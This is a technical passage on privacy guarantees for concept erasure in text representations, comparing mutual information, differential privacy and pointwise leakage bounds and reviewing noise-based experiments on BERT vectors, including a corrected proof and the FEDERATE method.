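At ε = 1, the general bound is more than four times the true maximum for a balanced two-valued concept. Part of the gap is easy to remove, because the sum over pairs of concept values includes each value paired with itself, where the divergence is zero. These pairs carry half of the weight in this case, so setting their terms to zero lowers the bound from 0.462 to 0.231 nats.

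A better bound also uses what X reveals about the concept before the mechanism acts. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) shows that a mechanism with LDP on inputs shrinks the divergence between any two input distributions by a factor of at least tanh²(ε/2). Applied to each term in the formula for mutual information, this gives

I(A;Z) ≤ tanh²(ε/2) · I(A;X).

At ε = 1 the factor is 0.214. I(A;X) can't exceed the concept's entropy, so at most 0.148 nats about a balanced two-valued concept can leak. For a trait that 1% of people have, the entropy is only 0.056 nats and the bound is 0.012 nats.

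Total variation distance also shrinks, to at most tanh(ε/2) times its original value. Nuradha, George and Hirche (2026) restate this earlier result in *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms* and recover a related one, that the divergence between two output distributions is at most ε · tanh(ε/2) times the total variation distance between the input distributions. If the best possible probe on the original vectors has a balanced accuracy of 60%, the distance is 0.2. After a mechanism with ε = 1, the distance is at most 0.092, so no probe can exceed a balanced accuracy of 54.6%.

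To use the 60% figure, however, the developer needs an upper limit on how well any probe could read the concept from X, and testing particular probes can't establish one. For gender in BERT vectors, the improvement would be negligible anyway, since probes read gender from them almost perfectly. The concept's entropy is a safer starting point because it depends only on how common each value of the concept is.

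### Differential privacy as conditional mutual information

Differential privacy for databases also has an interpretation in terms of mutual information. Let R₁, …, Rₙ be the records in a database, and let R₋ᵢ stand for all of them except Rᵢ. Cuff and Yu define mutual-information differential privacy by the condition

I(Rᵢ; Z | R₋ᵢ) ≤ μ nats

for every record i and every joint distribution of the records. The conditional mutual information on the left is what Z reveals about record i to an adversary who already knows all the others. Cuff and Yu argue that the usual definition assumes this adversary implicitly when it compares databases that differ in one record.

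Their main theorem places the new condition between two standard ones. Ordinary differential privacy with parameter ε implies it with μ = ε · tanh(ε/2), by the argument already given. In turn, it implies approximate differential privacy, which tolerates a small additive error δ:

P(E) ≤ e^ε · Q(E) + δ.

A limit of μ keeps the total variation distance between the outputs of neighbouring databases to at most √(2μ), which is approximate differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = √(2μ). At μ = 0.005, the distance is at most 0.1. Such a limit doesn't imply ordinary differential privacy, and rare disclosure is again a counterexample.

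When either the records or the outputs have a limited number of possible values, approximate differential privacy also implies the mutual-information condition. The two are then equivalent in the sense that a small enough parameter in one guarantees any desired level of the other. The limit obtained by converting can be much higher than necessary. For a two-valued record with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, Cuff and Yu's formula gives a limit of 0.134 nats, although the true maximum is 0.0069 nats, or 0.01 bits.

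When the database contains one record, as when a mechanism processes one person's vector, there are no other records to condition on. The condition then limits I(X;Z) even under the distribution of X that makes it largest, so it is much stronger than a mutual information figure calculated for one dataset.

Cuff and Yu's version also makes it easy to limit the total leakage from several releases. The chain rule splits the information in a series of outputs into one term per output. If the mechanisms use independent randomness, each term is at most the leakage of that output alone, so the total is at most the sum of the individual limits. If they reuse randomness, the total may exceed that sum. In Cuff and Yu's example, one release hides a record by adding a random number to it, wrapping around at the largest value, and a second release publishes the random number. Neither output alone reveals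 anything about the record, but together they reveal it completely.

LDP on inputs adds up in the same way, but LDP with respect to the concept doesn't, even with independent randomness. Two outputs that each satisfy ε = 0 can together reveal the concept, as the two binary digits do in the earlier example.

### Why approximate privacy needs a limit on the number of values

Developers often accept a δ because common mechanisms, including Gaussian noise, require one. It has little effect on the best probe's accuracy. Cuff and Yu derive the smallest total variation bound that follows from ε and δ, and for a two-valued concept this bound limits balanced accuracy to (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 1, increasing δ from 0 to 0.01 raises the limit from 73.1% to 73.4%.

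Mutual information is more sensitive, because δ alone can't bound it. Suppose a mechanism releases its input unchanged with probability δ and a blank otherwise. It satisfies approximate differential privacy with ε = 0, but for N equally likely inputs it leaks δ · log N, which has no upper limit as N grows. With N = 2 and δ = 0.01, this is the rare-disclosure release and leaks 0.01 bits. A BERT vector stored as 768 numbers of 32 bits each has up to 2^24,576 possible values. If all of them were equally likely, releasing the vector 1% of the time would leak about 246 bits.

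The proof for ordinary differential privacy fails when δ is above zero because the ratio r no longer has a maximum. An output that reveals one input is impossible under another, so the divergence between the two inputs' output distributions is infinite. Nuradha and colleagues restore a divergence bound by requiring every output to have at least some minimum probability. They note that some known mechanisms don't meet this requirement. In every example they tried, their bound was better than one other researchers derived at about the same time.

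For erasure, the missing limit can come from the concept having few values. If a mechanism satisfies approximate LDP on inputs, averaging over the vectors for each concept value shows that it satisfies the same condition with respect to the concept. Gender has only two values here, however many the vector has. Kairouz and colleagues found the mechanism that leaks the most for two-valued data. It discloses the value with probability δ and otherwise uses randomised response. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, it leaks 0.117 nats about a balanced concept, only slightly more than the 0.111 nats without δ. So approximate LDP can certify low average leakage about a named concept with few values, but it can't give a useful limit for every concept at once. Approximate LDP also allows the mechanism to reveal the concept with certainty for a fraction δ of people.

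### A private count that leaks nearly nine bits

In the paper that introduced information privacy, du Pin Calmon and Fawaz proved that a differentially private release can leak any amount of information. Their example is a count of the people in a database with some property. Changing one person's record changes the count by at most 1, so adding Laplace noise with scale 1/ε makes the release ε-differentially private. The density of this noise falls by a factor e^ε for each unit of distance from zero, so shifting the true count by 1 changes the probability of any output by at most that factor.

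Take ε = 0.1, which gives noise with an average size of 10. Suppose the database has 102,300 people and the adversary knows that the true count is a multiple of 100, with all 1,024 possibilities from 0 to 102,300 equally likely. The adversary rounds the released number to the nearest multiple of 100. This fails only if the noise exceeds 50 in size, which happens with probability e^−5, or 0.7%. The count has 10 bits of entropy, and du Pin Calmon and Fawaz's formula shows that the release leaks at least

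(1 − e^−5) · log₂ 1,024 − 1 = 8.9 bits.

The subtracted bit accounts for the adversary's uncertainty about whether the rounding succeeded. A more careful calculation using Fano's inequality, which relates uncertainty to the probability of error, raises the figure to about 9.9 bits.

How can this be consistent with a bound of 0.005 nats at ε = 0.1? That bound applies when every two inputs are ε-indistinguishable. Here only databases that differ in one record are. To get from one count to the next, 100 people's records have to change, and each change can contribute another factor e^ε. Wu, Xia and He (2017), in *Information Theory of Data Privacy*, recall the general rule, known as group privacy: databases that differ in s records are sε-indistinguishable. Any two databases of n records are therefore nε-indistinguishable, and Cuff and Yu's argument gives

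I(R₁, …, Rₙ; Z) ≤ nε nats.

For 102,300 people and ε = 0.1, the upper bound is 10,230 nats, or nearly 15,000 bits, so a leakage of 10 bits doesn't contradict it. Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz mention an upper bound proportional to εn. In their theorem, the database can grow until the leakage passes any chosen target, while the upper bound holds for a database of fixed size. Their statement that differential privacy guarantees nothing about leakage is therefore true only if the number of records has no limit.

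Ünsal and Önen describe similar bounds from earlier work, including one of 3εn that holds for any distribution of the records. For independent, evenly split binary records, the bound falls to 1.5ε²n, which is much smaller when ε is small. Independence also lowers the limit in Cuff and Yu's framework, because the leakage about the whole database is then at most the sum of the limits for single records. For the 102,300 people, this limit is 511 nats, compared with 10,230 without assuming independence.

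### What a count can reveal about one person

Most people care more about what a database reveals about them than about its total leakage. Cuff and Yu show that if the records are independent, an adversary who knows the other records learns at least as much about a person from the release as one who doesn't. The conditional limit therefore also covers an adversary who knows nothing. In the example, the release would then leak at most 0.005 nats about any one person.

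Correlated records remove this protection. Cuff and Yu consider a database in which every record is a copy of the same coin toss. An adversary who knows all the other records already knows the last one and learns nothing from the release, so the conditional mutual information is zero and the condition holds. But an adversary who starts with no records can read the coin toss from the noisy average and learns almost a full bit about everyone. Wu and colleagues give a more natural example, in which 100 descendants of one man contribute their genomes to a database. If each record has a limit of ε = 0.1, all 100 together have a limit of 10, which would allow the odds on some fact about the man to change by a factor of about 22,000.

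In *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025) used PML to measure how much a single output can reveal about a person's record. A mechanism is differentially private with parameter ε exactly when every record's PML is at most ε under all distributions where records are independent. For correlated records, they proved that for any ε there are differentially private releases whose PML is arbitrarily close to that of publishing a person's record unchanged.

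The construction starts with one binary record, which is 0 with probability, say, 10%. All the other records match it with probability, say, 50%. Otherwise, they form any other pattern with equal probability, so about half of them are ones in a large database. The mechanism releases the fraction of ones with Laplace noise. As the database grows, an output of zero or less almost certainly comes from a database of all zeros, so it raises the probability that the first record is 0 from 10% to nearly 100%. The PML approaches log 10, or 2.30 nats, which is the most that any release could leak about this record.

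Saeidian and colleagues acknowledge that correlations this strong may be considered pathological, but add that the result still holds if the probability of a full match falls as the database grows, for example in proportion to 1/n. The result is then more general but less alarming, because the revealing outputs also become rare. With 1,000 other records and a match probability of 1 in 1,000, an output of zero or less would occur about once in 20,000 releases. The average leakage would be small, although the PML would still be near its maximum.

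One remedy is to make any two databases indistinguishable, however many records differ. Cuff and Yu discuss this condition as free-lunch privacy. It is local differential privacy with the whole database as the input, so it limits leakage about every record and every group of records, whatever the correlations. Another remedy is Bayesian differential privacy, which protects each record from adversaries who know any subset of the others. It permits more useful releases than free-lunch privacy, but the developer has to assume a distribution for the records.

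An eraser that satisfies LDP for a person's whole vector protects against correlations within that vector. The protection is weaker if the developer sets ε separately for each word of a text or each number in a vector. Suppose a text in a language with gendered endings contains 21 words that each reveal the writer's gender, and a mechanism applies randomised response with ε = 1 to each ending. Each ending is then correct 73.1% of the time, but a majority vote over all 21 gives the right gender 98.9% of the time. The limit for the whole text is ε = 21. If the mechanism had satisfied ε = 1 for the whole text, no probe could have identified the gender correctly more than 73.1% of the time.

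## Are worst-case measures stronger than mutual information, and what do they cost?

The rare-disclosure and uniform-noise releases leak the same mutual information about the concept, but the other measures separate them:

| Measure, for the concept | Rare disclosure | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.010 bits | 0.010 bits |
| Maximal leakage | 0.014 bits | 0.161 bits |
| PML of the most revealing output | 1 bit | 0.161 bits |
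| LIP parameter | infinite | 0.126 nats (0.181 bits) |
| LDP parameter | infinite | 0.237 nats (0.342 bits) |

Uniform noise is about 11 times worse than rare disclosure when measured by maximal leakage. Rare disclosure is worse under the per-output measures PML, LIP and LDP, because they depend on the most revealing output, however rare it is. A developer has reason to use maximal leakage if the concern is a firm sorting thousands of job applications, and should use the per-output measures if the concern is exposing individuals.

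The per-output measures are strictly stronger than the averages. If any of them is at most ε, both averages are at most ε nats. The reverse does not hold for LIP and LDP, whose parameters are infinite under rare disclosure even though both averages are tiny.

For a balanced two-valued concept, the choice among the three per-output measures hardly matters. Let m be the highest probability that any output gives to either value. Then

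PML = log 2m, LIP = log 1/(2(1 − m)), LDP = log m/(1 − m).

All three measures rise with m, so a limit on one gives exact limits on the others. This fails only for concepts that are rare or have many values.

All the measures except LDP on inputs are zero exactly when erasure is perfect, meaning that Z is independent of the concept. These measures can therefore differ only for erasers that leave some leakage. LDP on inputs is zero only when Z reveals nothing about X.

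### What a mutual information bound already guarantees

For a balanced two-valued concept, I(A;Z) equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the output distributions for A=0 and A=1, an identity that *A Tight Composition Theorem for the Randomized Query Complexity of Partial Functions* (2020) proves in a few lines. Briët and Harremoës (2008), in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, worked out which values this divergence can take for a given total variation distance T. In bits, with h for the entropy of a two-way split, their result is

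1 − h((1 − T)/2) ≤ I(A;Z) ≤ T.

These limits extend the earlier calculation at 0.01 bits to every level of leakage. Rare-disclosure releases reach the upper limit, and uniform-noise releases reach the lower one.

Read in the other direction, the two limits turn a bound on mutual information into a bound on every probe:

| Mutual information | Balanced accuracy of the best probe | Largest share of people fully exposed |
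|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 55% to 68.4% | 10% |
| 0.01 bits | 50.5% to 55.9% | 1% |
| 0.001 bits | 50.05% to 51.9% | 0.1% |

To keep every probe at or below 51% accuracy, a developer needs to limit mutual information to about 0.00029 bits, which is 16 times as large as the limit that the general cost bound of Makhdoumi and colleagues requires. Since maximal leakage is log(1 + T) here, a bound on either measure also bounds the other. For gender, then, maximal leakage mostly restates a mutual information certificate in units that are easier to interpret.

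The last column follows from how much uncertainty each output can remove. With a balanced concept, no output can make the adversary less certain than before, and an output that reveals the concept removes one bit of uncertainty, so the share of people who receive such an output can't exceed the mutual information in bits. An output that makes the adversary 90% sure removes 0.53 bits, so if the mutual information is 0.01 bits, at most 1.9% of people can receive an output that revealing.

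The conversion gets much worse for unbalanced concepts. *A Tight Composition Theorem* also shows that if the rarer value has probability p, the mutual information is at least 2p times what it would be for a balanced concept. For a trait that 1% of people have, 0.01 bits could thus correspond to 0.5 bits in a balanced population, which guarantees only that no probe has a balanced accuracy above 89%.

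In *On Local Mutual-Information Privacy*, Ngo, Östman and Graell i Amat (2024) asked what mutual information implies about approximate LDP, which tolerates an additive error δ. They first assume that the mutual information between a mechanism's input and output is at most μ bits for every input distribution. Raising ε then lowers the δ they can guarantee, but only to a floor, which is about 1.9% at μ = 0.01 bits. A release at this floor outputs a special symbol for about 1.9% of the people with one concept value and for nobody else, so the symbol reveals their concept value. When μ is 1 bit or more, there is no guarantee.

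The second result concerns LIP when the mutual information is known for only one distribution. It gives a floor of 1 − 2^−μ, or 0.7% at 0.01 bits, which is too low. Mutual information is an average over people, so it can be small even when a release fully reveals a rare group's trait. The earlier release that reveals a trait of one person in 1,000 has mutual information of 0.011 bits. Its output "no trait" goes to 99.9% of people but never to anyone with the trait, so LIP fails unless δ is at least 0.999.

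In the opposite direction, Ngo and colleagues partly repair a weakness of approximate LDP. A single pair of ε and δ can't limit mutual information when X has unlimited values, but the full curve of δ against ε can:

I(X;Z) ≤ ∫ (1 + e^−ε) δ(ε) dε nats, over all ε from 0 upward.

In the earlier example, where Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10 hides a gender coded as −1 or +1, the integral gives 0.02 nats, four times the true value for a balanced concept. They conclude that mutual information is useful for analysing a mechanism but shouldn't be the target when designing one.

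### What it costs to protect everything

LDP on inputs needs no knowledge of the data, but at ε = 1 it limits the information Z keeps about X, including useful content, to 0.67 bits. The limit is tighter when X has few possible values. *Local Differential Privacy Is Equivalent to Contraction of E_γ-Divergence* (2021) bounds I(X;Z) by the entropy of X times the factor by which the mechanism shrinks divergences. That factor is at most 0.214 at ε = 1, so the bound for four equally likely words is 0.43 bits. The best LDP mechanism keeps 0.17 bits. Pairing the words by role instead keeps 1 bit and leaks nothing about gender.

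Worst-case measures also require much more noise than mutual information does to protect a long vector. Suppose each of BERT's 768 numbers lies between −1 and 1. Ngo and colleagues prove that, for a given noise power and input power, independent Gaussian noise leaks the least in the worst case. Their formula implies that noise with a standard deviation of about 24 per number is enough to keep I(X;Z) below 1 bit. Keeping maximal leakage below 1 bit takes a standard deviation of about 880. LDP at ε = 1 with Laplace noise takes about 2,200, because two vectors can differ by 2 in every number and the noise must be scaled to the sum of those differences. These guarantees aren't equivalent, but even the weakest requires noise with a standard deviation about 24 times the largest value a number can take.

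Limiting only the leakage about the concept avoids this loss, because the mechanism can pass on whatever is unrelated to the concept. However, the developer then needs the joint distribution of A and X.

### The best mechanism for a named concept

In *Data Sanitisation Protocols for the Privacy Funnel with Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2020), Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Tong and Škorić assume the joint distribution is known and look for the mechanism that keeps the most information about X while satisfying LIP or LDP with respect to the concept.

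Replacing the funnel's limit on I(A;Z) with LIP or LDP makes the problem easier to solve. Both are sets of linear inequalities, so the permitted mechanisms form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. I(X;Z) is convex in the mechanism, and a convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. A program can therefore find the best mechanism by checking every corner, without getting stuck at one that is only locally best.

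For LDP, the program has to search over whole mechanisms. If X has N values, the allowed mechanisms form a polytope with N² − N dimensions. For LIP, the program can treat each output z separately, as a distribution P(x|z) over the original values. LIP limits what this distribution can imply about the concept, and the distributions within that limit form a polytope with only N − 1 dimensions. The program lists the corners of this polytope, then solves a linear problem to find the mixture of corners with the lowest average entropy among those that average to the true distribution of X.

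For the four words at ε = 0, every output must give male and female words half the probability each. At each corner, one male word and one female word share all the probability, so the entropy is 1 bit. Mixing king–queen equally with waiter–waitress gives the right overall distribution and keeps 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information about the word. At ε = 0.1, the corners split 54.8% to 45.2%, and the best mechanism keeps 1.007 bits. The extra 0.007 bits are all information about gender, because each word determines the gender.

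Experiments compared LDP with LIP on ten random joint distributions of a two-valued concept and a five-valued X. At ε = 0.5, finding the best LDP mechanism took 133 seconds on average, compared with 0.02 seconds for LIP. LIP at the same ε is less strict, so its best mechanism keeps at least as much information, but the difference was small. LIP at ε/2 implies LDP at ε, and its best mechanism was also much faster to find and kept only slightly less information than the best LDP mechanism. A developer who wants an LDP certificate for a concept can therefore design for LIP at half the ε and accept a small loss of information.

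Five values are very few, though, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the dimension. Some searches for the best LIP mechanism on 1994 US census records didn't finish in a reasonable time when the concept was occupation, which has 15 values, and X was education, relationship or sex. A developer would have to group raw BERT vectors into a small number of types before running this method on them.

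For larger problems, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues propose conditional reporting, which applies randomised response to the concept. If the concept's value comes out unchanged, the mechanism releases the true X. Otherwise it releases a random X drawn from people with the substituted value. On the census data, this kept less information than the best LIP mechanism but generally more than optimised unary encoding, a standard LDP method that reports a noisy yes or no for each possible value. Neither conditional reporting nor ordinary randomised response on X was consistently better. On synthetic data, conditional reporting did better on average when X had many more values than the concept.

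The method needs the concept as an input, or an X that determines it. At strict settings, it also loses other information about many people. With gender and a randomised-response parameter of 0.1, about 47.5% of people would be represented by the vector of a random person of the other gender, which does not reflect their own occupation.

*A Linear Reduction Method for Local Differential Privacy and Log-lift* (Ding, Liu and Farokhi, 2021) uses an even simpler rule: release X unchanged with probability 1 − α, and otherwise draw a new value from the whole population. The overall distribution stays the same, and every P(z|a) moves a fraction α of the way toward it. When the lifts are close to 1, the LIP and LDP parameters both shrink by a factor of about 1 − α. At α = 1 both parameters are zero, and the released value contains no information about X.

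A mechanism that also has access to the concept can leave most records unchanged, moving only the excess from values that are too common in one group to values that are too rare. In the paper's example, the concept has two values, with shares of 30% and 70%, and X has four. Perfect erasure by this method leaves 79% of records unchanged, whereas the simple rule replaces all of them with random draws. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of access to the concept. Because X has more values than the concept, a better mechanism that uses only X could also keep some information at zero leakage.

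### Adversaries who know something else

A certificate for the concept can fail when the adversary has other information about the person. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give the example of a release that contains people's heights and is meant to hide whether they are obese. Height is only weakly related to obesity, so the release satisfies LIP with a fairly small ε. But an adversary who knows someone's weight can use the height to calculate their body mass index.

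Their remedy, side-channel-resistant LIP, treats X as a list of attributes and requires

e^−ε ≤ P(z|a,s) / P(z|s) ≤ e^ε

for every concept value a, every output z and every possible piece of side information s, where s gives the values of any subset of the attributes. With an empty subset, the condition is ordinary LIP.

The stricter condition also restores a rule for adding up leakage. Suppose separate mechanisms process the attributes, and each satisfies LIP with its own ε whatever the adversary knows about the others. Then the combined release satisfies side-channel-resistant LIP with the sum of the ε values. Ordinary LIP has no such rule. For example, the two binary digits that reveal gender only in combination each satisfy ordinary LIP at ε = 0, but neither satisfies the stricter condition for any finite ε.

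Side information makes it harder to find a mechanism. The fast LIP method relies on a single distribution of X, but each possible s creates a new one. The researchers therefore divide ε equally among the attributes and optimise each mechanism separately, which may not give the best overall result. With three attributes of three, three and four values, finding the best ordinary LIP mechanism was on average 476 times as fast as finding the side-channel-resistant mechanisms, which also kept considerably less information. Both the stricter requirement and the equal division contribute to that loss. A vector of 768 numbers has 2^768 subsets to protect against, so a developer would have to decide which side information is realistic.

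### How much utility does pointwise leakage save?

PML can allow zero probabilities, which LDP never does. Song and Oechtering (2026), in *Worst-Case Utility Privacy Mechanism via Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, use this freedom to design mechanisms that rule out some of the least useful outputs while meeting a strict PML limit. *Privacy-Utility Trade-offs Under Multi-Level Point-Wise Leakage Constraints* (2026) sets different limits for different outputs, so that some can leak nothing and others a little. For small leakage, it finds simple optimal designs with only two outputs, but these require the matrix that links concept and data to be invertible, so X can have only as many values as the concept. In general, it approximates the problem by a linear program.

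A less restrictive privacy measure could give weaker protection against probes. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues, 2026) measures that protection by the largest fraction of the total variation distance between two input distributions that can remain after the mechanism is applied. In one example with four inputs and four outputs, each input never produces one output, different for each input, and produces the other three with probability ⅓ each. The mechanism's LDP parameter is infinite, but its PML is only log 4/3, or 0.29 nats, if the inputs are equally likely. At most a third of any total variation distance remains, so no probe can recover a two-valued attribute of the input with a balanced accuracy above 66.7%.

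A developer would need ε = log 2 to guarantee the same limit on probes through LDP. With four equally likely inputs, the best mechanism that satisfies this keeps 0.08 bits of information about X. The mechanism with zeros keeps 0.42 bits, but each of its outputs rules out one input with certainty.

Their theorem covers mechanisms whose PML stays below ε for every distribution that gives each of the N inputs a probability of at least c. The surviving fraction is then at most

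(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε(1 − Nc) + 1),

or 1 if the formula gives more. As c approaches zero the requirement becomes LDP, and the formula gives the familiar tanh(ε/2). If c is 1/N, only the uniform distribution qualifies and the formula becomes e^ε − 1. At ε = 0.1, at most 5% of the distance survives under LDP and 10.5% under the PML condition. At ε = 1, LDP still limits the fraction to 46%, while PML for the uniform distribution alone gives no limit. The same fraction bounds how much of I(A;X) can survive as I(A;Z), so these mechanisms also come with a mutual information certificate for every concept.

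Adding a limit on total variation to LDP also strengthens the guarantee. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* shows that if the output distributions of any two inputs are at most η apart in total variation, the mechanism reduces Kullback–Leibler divergence to at most η · tanh(ε/2) times its original value. At ε = 8, LDP alone allows up to 99.9% of the divergence to remain. Adding η = 0.1 lowers this limit to 10%.

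Some of PML's reported advantage over LDP comes from comparing different guarantees at the same ε. Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions*, added Laplace noise to two binary columns of census data, income and sex. At equal ε, noise calibrated to PML kept significantly more information than noise calibrated to LDP. But if the two values are equally common and coded as −1 and +1, a PML limit of 0.5 nats requires noise of scale 1.29, while an LDP limit of 0.5 requires a scale of 4. An output can then make the adversary up to 82% sure of someone's value under the PML limit, compared with 62% under the LDP limit. If the developer instead sets a limit on the adversary's confidence, both measures require the same noise.

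PML still has an advantage over LDP when the data distribution rules out the cases that make LDP so strict, as in the example with four inputs. To use this advantage, the developer has to know or estimate the distribution. The 2025 paper also calculates how much estimation weakens the guarantee when the mechanism is known and only the frequencies of its inputs are uncertain. With two equally common values in a sample of 10,000 people, a PML limit of 0.1 nats rises to 0.107, and this higher limit fails with a probability of at most one in a billion. For the same precision, the sample must grow roughly in proportion to the number of possible inputs. A large enough sample is feasible for gender or occupation, but not for a distribution over whole BERT vectors.

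## What happened when differential privacy was tried on text representations?

A developer can establish local differential privacy (LDP) on inputs without knowing how vectors are distributed, which makes it attractive for text. Since 2020, researchers have added noise to text representations and tested whether attackers could still infer gender, age or race. The attackers often recovered little, but the guarantees at those noise levels were too weak to rule out recovering almost everything.

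### Noise on BERT's output

*Differentially Private Representation for NLP* (Lyu, He and Li, 2020) describes a method for protecting someone whose phone turns a text into a vector and sends it to a server for classification. The method splits a trained BERT classifier between the phone and the server. The phone runs BERT, rescales the vector so that its smallest number is 0 and its largest is 1, and adds independent Laplace noise to every number. The server runs the remaining layers, which it has trained on vectors with the same amount of noise.

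Their definition of privacy compares two texts that differ in one word. This is weaker than LDP on whole texts, because many words can reveal the writer's gender. But the rescaling confines every text's vector to the same range, so their proof would have covered any two texts if it had been correct.

The experiments used three datasets: US reviews from Trustpilot (classified by sentiment), blog posts (by topic) and news articles (by topic). The attacker was a small neural network that tried to infer the writer's gender and age group from the reviews and blog posts, and which of five people the news articles named. The table gives results at ε = 0.05, the strictest setting. For news, the attacker's figures are F1 scores, which are lowered by both missed names and false alarms.

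| | Reviews | Blog posts | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy without noise | 85.5% | 97.1% | 78.8% |
| Task accuracy with noise | 85.7% | 96.7% | 80.9% |
| Attacker without noise | 65.3% | 66.1% | 76.8 |
| Attacker with noise | 61.6% | 50.3% | 45.6 |
| Always guessing the most common value | 63.6% | 53.0% | 50.7 |

The noise seemed to reduce task accuracy very little. Accuracy varied by at most 1.5 points as ε went from 0.05 to 5, and Lyu and colleagues were surprised to find no clear relationship between accuracy and ε. Attackers did better as ε rose, most clearly on the news articles.

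The review results are weak evidence of privacy, because even without noise the attacker barely beat guessing. The news results are more informative. For one of the named people, the attacker's balanced accuracy was 89% without noise, 69% after adversarial training (which trains the encoder to defeat a probe) and 50% with noise.

The effect on fairness was mixed. At ε = 0.05, the gap in sentiment accuracy between men's and women's reviews fell from 1.6 to 0.5 points, while the same gap for blog topics rose from 2.2 to 2.3. The gap between age groups fell from 1.5 to 0.1 points on the blogs but rose from almost zero to 0.3 on the reviews. The news classifier was less accurate on articles that named a given person, and noise reduced that gap by 2 to 5 points for the three people reported.

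### The mistake in the proof

The Laplace mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy if the noise has scale Δ/ε. The sensitivity, Δ, is the largest possible sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in two inputs' vectors. Lyu and colleagues set Δ = 1 because no single number can change by more than 1 after rescaling.

Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues (2022), in *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders*, pointed out that all the numbers in a vector can change at once. The vectors (0, 1, …, 1) and (1, 0, …, 0) are both possible after the rescaling, and if each has D numbers, the distance between them is D. The true privacy parameter is therefore D times the stated one. For a BERT vector of 768 numbers, the stated ε of 0.05 becomes 38.4, and a stated ε of 1 becomes 768.

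For a balanced two-valued concept, ε = 0.05 would have limited every probe to 51.2% accuracy, but at ε = 38.4 the limit is effectively 100%. Lyu and colleagues also proposed deleting a random share of the words first, and proved that deleting half of them lowers ε from 1 to 0.62. By the same formula, deleting half the words lowers the corrected ε from 768 to 767.3.

The classifier's 96.7% accuracy at naming a blog post's topic could have warned readers that something was wrong. A guarantee that covers any two texts limits what a vector reveals about the topic as well as about gender. The most common topic accounts for 34.2% of posts, so under such a guarantee at ε = 0.05, no classifier could name the topic correctly more than e^0.05 × 34.2% = 35.9% of the time.

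Correcting the proof doesn't fully explain this result. At ε = 0.05, the stated noise has scale 20 and is added to numbers between 0 and 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output for any text and the output for a vector whose numbers are all ½ is at most 0.00031 nats per number, or 0.24 nats for all 768. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most 0.345, so topic accuracy can't exceed 34.2% + 34.5%, or about 69%. The released representation must have had more numbers or a wider range than the paper describes, or received less noise. In any of these cases, the low attack scores don't show what noise of the stated size would achieve.

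### Noise plus an adversary

Maheshwari and colleagues repaired the proof with a different normalisation. Their system, FEDERATE, divides each vector by the sum of the absolute values of its numbers, so that this sum is always 1. By the triangle inequality, two such vectors are at most 2 apart, however many numbers they contain. Adding Laplace noise with scale 2/ε to every number therefore gives

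P(z|x) / P(z|x′) ≤ e^((ε/2) · distance) ≤ e^ε

for any two texts x and x′. This is LDP on inputs.

FEDERATE also trains against an adversary. One branch of the network predicts the task label from the noisy vector, and another branch, the adversary, predicts the concept. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to produce vectors that make the task label easier to predict and the concept harder to predict.

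The two main datasets were the Bias in Bios biographies and 200,000 tweets labelled with sentiment and dialect, a proxy for race. The researchers made the tweets a hard test by linking dialect to sentiment in the training data, where 80% of the tweets in African American English were happy, compared with 20% of those in standard English. The test data were balanced.

The baselines included INLP, training against one or three adversaries without noise, and adding noise without adversaries, which is Lyu and colleagues' approach with the proof corrected. Leakage is the accuracy of a new two-layer neural network trained to predict dialect or gender. For tweets, the fairness gap is the difference between dialect groups in how often the classifier recognises happy tweets. For biographies, it is the root mean square of the gender differences in how often the classifier recognises each of 28 occupations.

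| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: leakage | Tweets: fairness gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: leakage | Biographies: fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 72.1% | 86.6% | 26.3 | 79.3% | 75.9% | 15.9 |
| INLP | 67.6% | 80.3% | 9.2 | 76.0% | 59.9% | 12.8 |
| One adversary | 75.2% | 88.1% | 5.0 | 79.0% | 69.5% | 13.1 |
| Three adversaries | 75.3% | 88.0% | 2.1 | 79.3% | 68.2% | 13.4 |
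| Noise alone | 71.5% | 66.3% | 21.2 | 77.9% | 62.2% | 13.9 |
| FEDERATE | 75.2% | 61.7% | 1.8 | 77.8% | 56.9% | 11.0 |

FEDERATE had the lowest leakage and the smallest fairness gap on both datasets, and its task accuracy was close to the best. On the biographies, its leakage was about three points above 53.5%, the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender.

### What lowered the leakage?

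The formal guarantee can't explain these results, because FEDERATE used values of ε between 8 and 20. The next table compares the accuracy that LDP allows a probe on a balanced two-valued concept with what the attacker achieved:

| ε | Allowed by the guarantee | Tweets: noise alone | Tweets: FEDERATE | Biographies: noise alone | Biographies: FEDERATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.97% | 60.6% | 56.9% | 56.0% | 54.4% |
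| 12 | 99.9994% | 66.0% | 53.3% | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| 16 | 99.99999% | 67.7% | 62.0% | 60.3% | 57.9% |

Adversarial training alone can't explain these results either. On the tweets, training with one adversary and no noise left leakage slightly higher than no protection did. Noise alone cut leakage by 20 points, and adding an adversary cut it by about 5 more. Noise alone also leaked less than FEDERATE on two other datasets, one of facial attributes (59.0% against 65.5%) and one of census records (68.1% against 70.3%). So the noise accounts for most of the reduction in leakage, and the adversary helps on some datasets. The adversary matters more for fairness, since noise alone barely narrowed the fairness gap on the tweets.

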